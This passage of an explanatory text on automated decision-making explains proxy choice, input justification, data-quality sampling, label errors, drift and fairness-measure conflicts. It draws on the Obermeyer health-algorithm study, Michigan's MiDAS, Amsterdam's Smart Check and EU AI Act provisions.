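Robodebt's proxy was so crude that an arithmetic example exposes its flaw. A proxy can also be flawed even when it looks reasonable and predicts well, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. They wanted to find the patients who needed the help most, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It used insurance claims to do this, and race was not among its inputs.

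The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital with measures of actual health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated about US$1,800 a year less in costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

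The researchers then trained new models on the same data to predict different quantities. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted cost, and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's vendor to test a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Most of the bias therefore came from the choice of what to predict, and the vendor could largely correct it without collecting new data.

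Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent company of the algorithm's maker, and told it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that required hospitals and insurers with federal funding to look for discrimination risks in such tools from May 2025. This duty covered tools that used traits such as race, sex or age as inputs. It fits this case poorly, because checking the inputs would not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

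### A procedure for justifying each input

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments planning similar programmes document the basis for their assumptions and inputs, including data sources. A workable version for any decision system has four parts: a written reason for each input, a test with that input removed, a check against the real outcome, and a list of information the system lacks. The vendor can do most of the testing, but the employer has to supply the job-related reasons.

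The table uses invented figures to show how the hiring tool's record might look. With all its inputs, the model picks 71 good performers in every 100 when the vendor tests it on past recruits.

| Input | Written reason | Good performers per 100 without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-sample test | Applicants do a task from the job | 60 | Keep |
| Years of similar work | Experienced people need less training | 67 | Keep |
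| Commuting distance | People who live nearby may stay longer | 71 | Remove |
| Web browser used to apply | None | 69 | Undecided |

The written reason for using an input should explain how the input relates to the predicted quantity, and how that quantity relates to the question being decided. Saying "it improves the model" is not enough. For Robodebt, few officials would have wanted to sign the reason required, which was that a person's yearly income shows what they earned in a particular fortnight.

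The removal test involves retraining the model without a given input, then comparing its accuracy and the people it selects with the original model's results. If removing commuting distance from a hiring model does not reduce its accuracy, for example, it is hard to call that input necessary under data protection law, and it may also act as a proxy for race. The test should remove overlapping inputs together. If the model has both years of experience and a list of past jobs, it can reconstruct either from the other, so removing them one at a time will make both look useless.

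**The outcome check** is the most important part, because a removal test only shows whether an input helps to predict the chosen quantity. Past medical bills would pass that test in a model that predicts cost. The organisation needs a measure of the real outcome that does not come from the proxy, such as the chronic conditions in the health study or the hand calculations in the 2014 Robodebt analysis. This is difficult in hiring, because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The employer could give ten of its 200 interview places to randomly chosen applicants from the other 800 and track how those it hires perform. Ten a round is too few to prove much, but the results can be combined over several years.

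The list of missing information records facts that a careful person would want but the system does not have. Robodebt lacked the dates when people earned their income. The hiring tool may lack the reason for a career gap. For each item, the list should show who can supply it and whether the decision must wait until they do. Staff can then ask the applicant about the gap before deciding whether to reject her.

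### When a language model finds its own material

A conventional scoring model has a fixed set of inputs, so the vendor can justify them once. A language model that searches company files or the web may use different material for every applicant, so nobody can justify its inputs before it retrieves them. For example, it might find a professional licence for one applicant and, for another, marathon results that list her age group.

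The written reasons must cover which sources the system may consult and which searches it may run. An employer might let the system consult the application, the test results and the public register of licences, but block general web searches on applicants' names. A narrow list will occasionally exclude something useful, but it means every applicant is treated the same way and makes it much easier to comply with limits on the purposes for which information may be used.

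Removal tests have to be run on individual cases. The tester takes a sample of files, deletes one retrieved document at a time and reruns the assessment several times for each version, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. It also helps to add something irrelevant, such as the marathon results, to see whether the score changes. These tests do not measure the influence of what the model learned in its original training.

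The information that is missing also varies from case to case. If a search of the licence register fails, the model may treat the applicant as unlicensed. The system should have a short list of items it must find for every applicant, and pass the file to a recruiter when any of them is missing.

### Predictors that nobody can explain

One objection is that nobody can explain why some of the best predictors work. The economist Michael Housman found that customer service agents who used Firefox or Chrome stayed in their jobs 15% longer than those who used Internet Explorer or Safari, as the psychologist Adam Grant recounts in *Originals* (2016). Grant suggests that people who replace their computer's default browser show initiative, but that is a guess made after the fact. An employer that discards all such inputs will make somewhat worse hiring decisions, and some capable applicants will lose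 out to people with more conventional credentials.

US credit law partly accepts this. Lenders may use statistically sound scoring systems, and under the official commentary on the rules, a lender should disclose a factor such as the age of an applicant's car even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

Critics usually reply that correlation alone cannot justify a decision about a person. A rejected applicant cannot sensibly dispute the claim that her browser makes her a worse employee, and she could have changed it in a minute if she had known. The correlation may also disappear when computers start to come with a different browser, and an employer who doesn't know why the correlation exists cannot anticipate that.

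I think the reply is right for some decisions and too strong for others. Whether a woman received too much benefit last March is a question of fact that evidence can settle. A correlation may help officials choose whose file to check, but they should never use it to establish the debt. Whether someone will do a job well is a prediction, and every predictor, including years of experience, relies on how other people performed. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have measured whether patients get better. An unexplained input to a hiring tool should likewise need repeated checks against real performance, a clear gain over the inputs that people can explain, and disclosure to applicants. The browser does not yet meet these requirements, since its support is a single test in which it added two good performers per 100.

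## Checking that the information is accurate, complete and current

A relevant input can still have the wrong value. Years of similar work may be a reasonable input for the employer's hiring tool, but if the tool misreads a date, it scores the applicant on the wrong number of years. An organisation has to decide how many such errors it can tolerate, measure how many there are, and keep measuring, because correct information goes out of date.

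### What the law requires

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. This is more realistic than the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which required datasets to be free of errors and complete, a standard no large dataset meets. *Recital 67* also applies the requirement to labels, the answers a model learns from, and confirms that providers may still use privacy techniques, some of which deliberately blur the data. The Act does not set a percentage for "the best extent possible". A sensible reading is that a provider must look for errors, correct those it can with effort proportionate to the possible harm, and keep evidence that it did so.

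That duty falls on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use relevant and representative input data, but this requirement does not mention errors. The gap matters less for personal data, because the accuracy principle in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation, also covers deployers. They must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

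Whether information is accurate depends on its purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this in March 2025 in Deldits, a case about the gender recorded in an official register. A three-year-old address may accurately record where someone used to live, but it is not accurate enough for sending them a letter they must answer within ten days.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, separates this legal accuracy from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system's predictions are correct. Its *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information* advises organisations to record these predictions as statistically informed guesses. A score of 40 for someone who would have done the job well is therefore a bad prediction, but not necessarily inaccurate in the legal sense.

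In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". An error in a report breaks this rule only if the bureau's procedures were also unreasonable, so the rule may not be stricter than the European ones, despite its wording. For example, a bureau that matches court records to people by name alone will eventually put one person's conviction in another person's file, even if it copies the records carefully.

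Compliance with all these rules depends on an organisation's efforts, and none of them sets an acceptable error rate. The organisation has to choose its own limit and be able to defend it.

### Four measurements

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guidance on Data Quality* (2024) lists nine dimensions of data quality. Four of them are fairly easy to express as numbers, as the table shows with invented figures for the employer's 1,000 applications, each with 12 required entries.

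| Dimension | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Records that match a trusted source ÷ records checked | 294 of 300 (98%) |
| Completeness | Required entries present ÷ entries required | 11,640 of 12,000 (97%) |
| Consistency | Records that pass every logical rule ÷ records tested | 985 of 1,000 (98.5%) |
| Timeliness | Records within the age limit on the day of the decision ÷ all records | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |

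A logical rule might be that no job ends before it starts. The Canadian guidance measures timeliness as the delay between the period the data cover and when they become available. The age of the data on the day of the decision is more useful here, because a licence check can arrive promptly and then sit in a file for a year.

Software can calculate completeness, consistency and timeliness from the file itself. Checking accuracy takes more work, because someone has to compare the record with the original résumé or with information from the university or the licence register. This check is still needed when the other figures look good. If a parser enters 1 January 2000 whenever it can't read a date, the file will be complete and may well be consistent, even though those dates are only placeholders.

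The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning sets out such measures in more detail. Part 1 defines the terms, Part 2 the measures, Part 3 the requirements for managing data quality, Part 4 a process that includes labelling, and Part 5 the oversight that senior management should provide. The standards help an organisation choose and document its measurements, but the organisation still has to decide which results are acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues list the series among the standards that can support an assessment under the AI Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

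European standards bodies are drafting a separate standard for that purpose. As of June 2025, its outline had separate chapters on raw data, on annotations such as labels, and on maintaining and eventually retiring datasets (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*).

### How many records to check

When a file is too large to compare every record with its source, checking a random sample can still reveal errors, even if few records are wrong. Suppose 2% of the records are wrong. The chance that 150 randomly chosen records are all correct is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so a sample of that size will contain at least one error about 95% of the time.

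If 1% of the records in a file were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). An analyst who checks 300 records and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors is three divided by the number of records checked.

If the sample contains errors, the estimated error rate is less precise than people tend to expect. The six errors in the table's sample of 300 suggest a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer spots every error. If she misses half of them, a clean sample of 300 only shows that the rate is below about 2%. Random sampling is also not much use against deliberate corruption, because an attacker can do damage with very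 few false records.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one source or group. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 past applications, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. One employer supplied 500 of them from an old database, and 150 of those are wrong. That is an error rate of 30% for that employer and about 0.5% for everyone else. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of that employer's records, with four or five errors. An analyst who looks only at the total could easily approve the file.

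The solution is to sample each source and each group separately. This takes more work, since sampling 300 records from each of 20 employers means 6,000 checks. It therefore makes sense to start with old databases, scanned documents and formats that the parser handles badly. Sampling by age or ethnicity is harder because many employers do not hold that data.

### Errors in the answers a model learns from

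An error in input data usually harms the person it concerns, but an error in a training label can affect everyone the model scores later. If the vendor's training data label a good worker as a bad one, the model can become slightly more likely to underrate similar workers. Random labelling errors mostly make a model less accurate, while systematic ones teach it a false rule. If managers at several firms marked down everyone who took parental leave, a model trained on their ratings may learn to do the same.

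Wrong labels in the test data make a system's measured accuracy unreliable. This affects the accuracy figure that the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a provider to declare in the instructions for use.

Even the test sets that researchers rely on most contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten of these sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used software to flag examples where a model confidently disagreed with the label, then had people review them. They estimated that an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. These are minimum figures because people reviewed only the flagged examples.

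Newer tests for language models have the same weakness. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck questions from a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions had an error, such as a wrong answer key or unclear wording. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors, so the overall rate was a poor guide to that subject.

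Labels for organisational decisions are often harder to check than labels for photographs or exam questions, because a label such as "good performer" may be only one manager's opinion. One partial check is to have two managers rate the same people independently and correct their agreement for chance. If they agree on 80 of 100 employees and each rates 70 as good, they would be expected to agree on about 58 by chance. They therefore reached 22 of the 42 possible agreements above chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. A vendor should be cautious about training a model on such ratings. Even high agreement would not prove the ratings right, since the managers may share a prejudice.

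### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency acted on unchecked information when it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), and from October 2013 to August 2015 it decided most of these cases without human involvement.

A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, an opinion from 2020, describes the process:

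1. MiDAS compared employers' wage reports with benefit claims and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If she did not reply in time, or ticked certain answers, the rules produced a finding of intentional fraud. This could happen even if she had stated that she did not mean to give false information.
4. It sent notices that demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.
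5. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

The first step is a consistency check, which can show that two records disagree, but not which one is wrong, let alone that somebody lied. MiDAS, for example, had no way to establish whether a person intended to deceive.

Often the discrepancy did not exist. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while entitlement depended on each week. According to the same court's 2018 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, which relies on the claimants' allegations, MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's income over fortnights. If a woman lost her job five weeks into a quarter, her truthful report of no earnings in the other eight would look false. The consultants who proposed the averaging had recommended it only where the employer did not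 respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. They also wanted an examiner to review the system's decisions.

Missing and outdated information made matters worse. MiDAS treated the lack of a reply as evidence of fraud, but some claimants had moved or had stopped using their online accounts when their benefits ended. The agency wrote to Kristen Mendyk at an old address and billed her $32,748, most of it penalties. It collected almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages, even as some of its letters came back undelivered. She said she had reported a wrong amount by mistake, but later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency.

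According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015. When it finally reviewed the information he had sent, it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it returned the money.

Penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That year the state re-examined 22,427 of the computer's findings and judged 93% of them wrong. It then reviewed all remaining findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

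| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer opened the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But it did not help nearly enough. According to the court, staff could decide cases by the same rules as the computer, and they would have been looking at much the same bad data. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases that involved staff. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of them. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it already held information that had arrived after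 the decision. In 5%, there had been no overpayment.

A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The state maintained that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. Even if the state was right, the penalties in those cases were unjustified because they were for fraud.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and the state later banned findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The state refunded about $20.8 million after the review. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The settlement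 covered about 3,200 people, whereas the state's review had involved almost 50,000. In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court ruled that the four remaining claimants could not recover damages from two agency supervisors because they had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

### Decay after launch

A system that passes every check at launch can still get worse, because the model doesn't change with the world. This is known as drift. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, so providers have to monitor them for drift.

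One common measure, which credit scorers call the population stability index, compares the people the system now assesses with those in its training data. Suppose 50% of the applicants in the training data had under five years' experience, 30% had five to ten, and 20% had more. This year the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. For each band, the analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of new divided by old. The three results add up to 0.18. By convention, credit scorers take no action on a value below 0.1, investigate one between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model if the value is higher.

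The index does not detect a change in what an input means. A carefully written cover letter may once have indicated a careful applicant, but it indicates much less now that chatbots write so many cover letters. The employer can discover such a change only by continuing to compare recruits' scores with their job performance.

Systems that retrieve documents can also start making errors even when the model hasn't changed. If the employer drops its degree requirement in March but leaves the old policy in the search index, a language model may find the old version and apply it in June. Each document should have an owner, a start date and an expiry date, and the software should remove superseded versions before it searches. Staff can test this by asking questions whose answers have recently changed.

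**Feedback**, where a system's decisions become its next training data, is the hardest kind of decay to notice. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects people with career gaps, and the vendor retrains it with each rejection counted as evidence of unsuitability, the new model will make the same mistake with more confidence. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to limit feedback in systems that continue to learn after launch, and Article 10 requires them to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

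If Michigan's agency had trained a new fraud model on the 62,784 findings before the review, about 70% of the model's fraud labels would have been wrong. Testing it on more cases from the same file would not have revealed the problem, because the same process produced those labels. Organisations should therefore record where each label came from, and should not train on the system's own decisions unless someone has checked them against separate evidence.

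### Why the checks come late

Organisations neglect these checks even though none is technically difficult. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews conducted with 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked in data or machine learning roles in industries such as banking, health and transport, and four did legal and compliance work at audit firms.

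Most of them knew the rules, or at least the data protection ones, but struggled to turn them into engineering checks. Even the word "accuracy" caused trouble, because lawyers took it to mean that a person's record was correct, while engineers thought of statistical patterns in a dataset that had already been transformed several times. An engineer could therefore report good accuracy without comparing any records with their sources.

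The data also passed through too many teams. Upstream teams collected it without knowing which fields mattered to the model, and downstream teams didn't know who had checked what. One data scientist at a bank said that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean going through five teams and seven tools. Deletion requests were another problem, because traces of deleted records remained in derived data and old training sets. The same must be true of many corrections. If the employer fixes a misread date in its main database, the wrong value may remain in other copies.

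Responsibility was unclear too. One analyst said their team had expected the legal department to review certain procedures, while the legal department believed the team was in charge of them. Managers seldom planned for quality work or rewarded it, so teams tended to do it when an audit approached or something broke. One engineer's team drew diagrams of its data flows only after a failure.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants mainly through professional contacts and events. They could not check what participants told them against the companies' systems. But most participants worked for large companies, and some thought smaller firms found compliance even harder.

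An employer can avoid some of this by tying the checks to events that will happen anyway. It could make a named person responsible for checking a fresh sample of 300 records before each new model version goes live and before each large hiring round. If errors in the sample exceed the limit, the employer would delay the launch or hiring round until someone has found the cause.

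## Testing for bias in the information and the outcomes

A hiring tool can put women at an unjustified disadvantage even if its vendor has checked every record in the training data against the original and found no errors. Accuracy checks only compare records with the facts, so bias tests are also needed to compare groups of people, both in the system's decisions and in the information behind them.

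From December 2027, Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Providers will also have to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Discrimination law already covers employers' decisions, whatever tools they use. In the EU, a neutral-looking rule that puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. None of these laws specifies which measure of bias to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

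### Where bias comes from and how to detect it

One source of bias is an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people over 55 submit 12% of the employer's applications but account for only 3% of the 10,000 past applications in the vendor's training data. The model has 300 examples of older applicants and may have learned little about which of them do well. Comparing the two shares takes a few minutes if somebody recorded ages. The analyst should then measure the model's accuracy separately for older applicants, because a group's share of the training data doesn't determine how well the model works for that group.

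Prejudiced labels are harder to find because the file looks complete. The analyst has to compare them with evidence not influenced by whoever assigned them. If saleswomen rated "average" by their managers sell 15% more than salesmen with the same rating, the ratings probably understate the women's work. Researchers found bias in the US health algorithm in much the same way, by comparing the illnesses of Black and white patients with equal scores. Without such evidence, assessors can re-rate a sample of work with the names removed.

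An input can also stand in for a protected trait. Deleting the "sex" field from the applications does little if the tool still uses career gaps and part-time work. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined a welfare system in a major European city that scored people partly on the languages they spoke, which are closely related to ethnic origin.

To find such inputs, the analyst can train a second model to guess each applicant's sex from the hiring tool's inputs. Always guessing "man" would be right for 59% of the employer's applicants who stated their sex. If the second model is right for 85% of them, the inputs contain a lot of information about sex, and the analyst can look for the ones the model relies on most. An employer may still have a good reason to use one of these inputs, just as it may for years of experience, which are related to age. But the written reason for such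 an input needs to be stronger.

Error rates can be unequal even when the tool selects men and women at the same rate. To compare error rates, the analyst needs to know how many good and poor performers the tool selected and rejected in each group. In hiring, employers rarely know how rejected applicants would have performed, which is another reason to give a few interview places to randomly chosen low scorers.

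Many organisations don't run any of these tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked whether its welfare risk model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

### The gap in the hiring case

Of the fictional employer's 1,000 applicants, 500 said they were men, 350 said they were women, and 150 did not say. Of the 1,000, 200 advanced to interview: 110 of the men (22%), 63 of the women (18%) and 27 of those who did not say.

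The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Here it is 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82. Under a US guideline from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool narrowly passes.

The gap may also be due to chance. The usual test divides it by its standard error, using the selection rate for both groups together (173 of 850, or 0.204):

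z = 0.04 ÷ √(0.204 × 0.796 × (1/500 + 1/350)) ≈ 1.4

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96. If the tool had no tendency to favour either sex, a gap at least this large would still occur in about 15% of hiring rounds. The data are compatible with anything from a 9-point advantage for men to a 1-point advantage for women, so they do not show that the tool is fair. If the next round produced identical figures, z for the two rounds together would be about 2.0, and the same gap would be significant.

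The four-fifths guideline can miss large differences in rejection rates when most people pass. If a basic eligibility check passed 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of pass rates would be 0.82, above the guideline's 0.8 threshold, but women would be ten times as likely as men to be rejected.

A bigger problem in this case is that 150 people did not state their sex. The analyst can't know what they would have answered, but she can calculate the two extremes.

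| Assumption about the 150 | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110 of 500 (22.0%) | 63 of 350 (18.0%) | 0.82 |
| The 27 who advanced are men, the other 123 women | 137 of 527 (26.0%) | 63 of 473 (13.3%) | 0.51 |
| The 27 who advanced are women, the other 123 men | 110 of 623 (17.7%) | 90 of 377 (23.9%) | 0.74, with men at the disadvantage |

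Neither extreme is likely. If the 150 divide between men and women as the other applicants do, and the men and women among them both advance at 18%, the ratio is 0.84. But the employer can't rule out a serious disadvantage for women, or even one for men, and both extremes would be statistically significant. An honest report of the test would therefore include the range as well as the 0.82. The best way to narrow the range is to get more people to answer, for instance by keeping the answers from recruiters and assuring applicants of this beforehand.

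The employer cannot tell from a ratio alone what caused a gap, but it can look for the cause by rescoring the same applications with one setting changed at a time. If turning off "degree required" for a job that needs no degree nearly eliminates the gap, the employer can fix the problem itself. If no setting makes a difference, the cause is more likely to be the vendor's model or real differences between the applicants.

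### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with complete data, a system that is fair by one reasonable measure can be unfair by another. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag applications for investigation. The office receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 50 of group A's contain a serious error, compared with 20 of group B's. In each group, the model misses 20% of the applications with a serious error, and 80% of its flags are correct. However, it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 group A applications that have no serious error (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 in group B (5%).

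| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 50 | 20 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 40 | 16 |
| All applications flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Correct applications flagged by mistake | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the model is equally good at finding errors in both. Yet someone in group A who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to face an investigation as someone in group B who did so. The general formula, where p is the share of faulty applications in the group (the base rate), is:

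false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different values of p but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The office could equalise the false positive rates, but only by letting precision or miss rates differ between the groups.

A duty to be "unbiased" can't require equality on every measure, so in practice it has to require the organisation to choose one, justify the choice by who is harmed by each kind of error, and report the others too. In a benefits office the most important error is probably investigating people wrongly, while in hiring it may be rejecting people who would have done the job well. The organisation should record its choice before it sees the results, because a provider that chooses afterwards can often find a measure on which its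 system looks fair.

It should also question the base rates. If investigators have always searched group A's files more thoroughly, they will have found more of its errors. Biased labels would then explain some of the difference between 50% and 20%, and some of the conflict between the measures.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials followed emerging best practices and spent a vast amount of time and money. They also gave Lighthouse Reports and its partners, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, several versions of the model and data on its results.

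Staff had been picking out suspicious applications by hand. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, that would lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection, and would not be biased against vulnerable groups. Investigations can be distressing, since officials may demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps carried out by staff after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

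Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The inputs did not include sex, nationality or ethnicity, though the designers knew that some inputs might act as proxies for them.

The training data came from past investigations, which caused two problems. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", but the manual process flagged only about 7% of the people it covered. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

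The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
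| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Judging by the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation by the city's standard, so the four measures could not all be equal for both groups. The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the manual process was.

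To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some examples count for more than others when the model learned. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to reduce in this way.

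The city then piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and this time the flags had real consequences. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the register. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the model.

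The model probably flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, a far higher share than among real applications. A higher cut-off could have fixed this. Nobody has given a convincing explanation for the reversed bias, though chance may have played a part in such a short pilot. The city also couldn't compare the model with its staff, because the model had completely replaced manual selection. The city would have learned more if it had continued to select a random share of applications by hand.

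Data protection law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the newsroom found no sign that anyone had altered the figures. The public entry was less reliable. In September 2025, two years after the pilot, it still contained the claim that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

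When base rates differ, a model cannot achieve equality on every measure, but a poor model can often improve on several at once, as the health algorithm did when its designers changed what it predicted. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. The researcher Hilde Weerts makes a more fundamental criticism in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, a Dutch university's news outlet. She argues that discrimination has deeper causes than optimisation can remove, and that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. Smart Check is some evidence for her view, although the tests did work in one important respect, because they led the city to stop after a few months, whereas Robodebt ran for years.

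### Testing needs sensitive data

Amsterdam could run its tests because it knew its applicants' nationality and sex. A private employer often does not know its applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law makes it hard to find out. Organisations may process "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so the employer needs only an ordinary legal basis to compare men and women.

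The AI Act's exception for bias testing originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. In July, the amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other AI systems and models. The recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, which can be biased even if they are not high-risk.

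Organisations may process special-category data under Article 4a only as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
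- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, can use the article's permission only if they are also looking for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The article states that it does not oblige them to test. An employer can therefore decline to check its hiring tool for ethnic bias, at least under this article.

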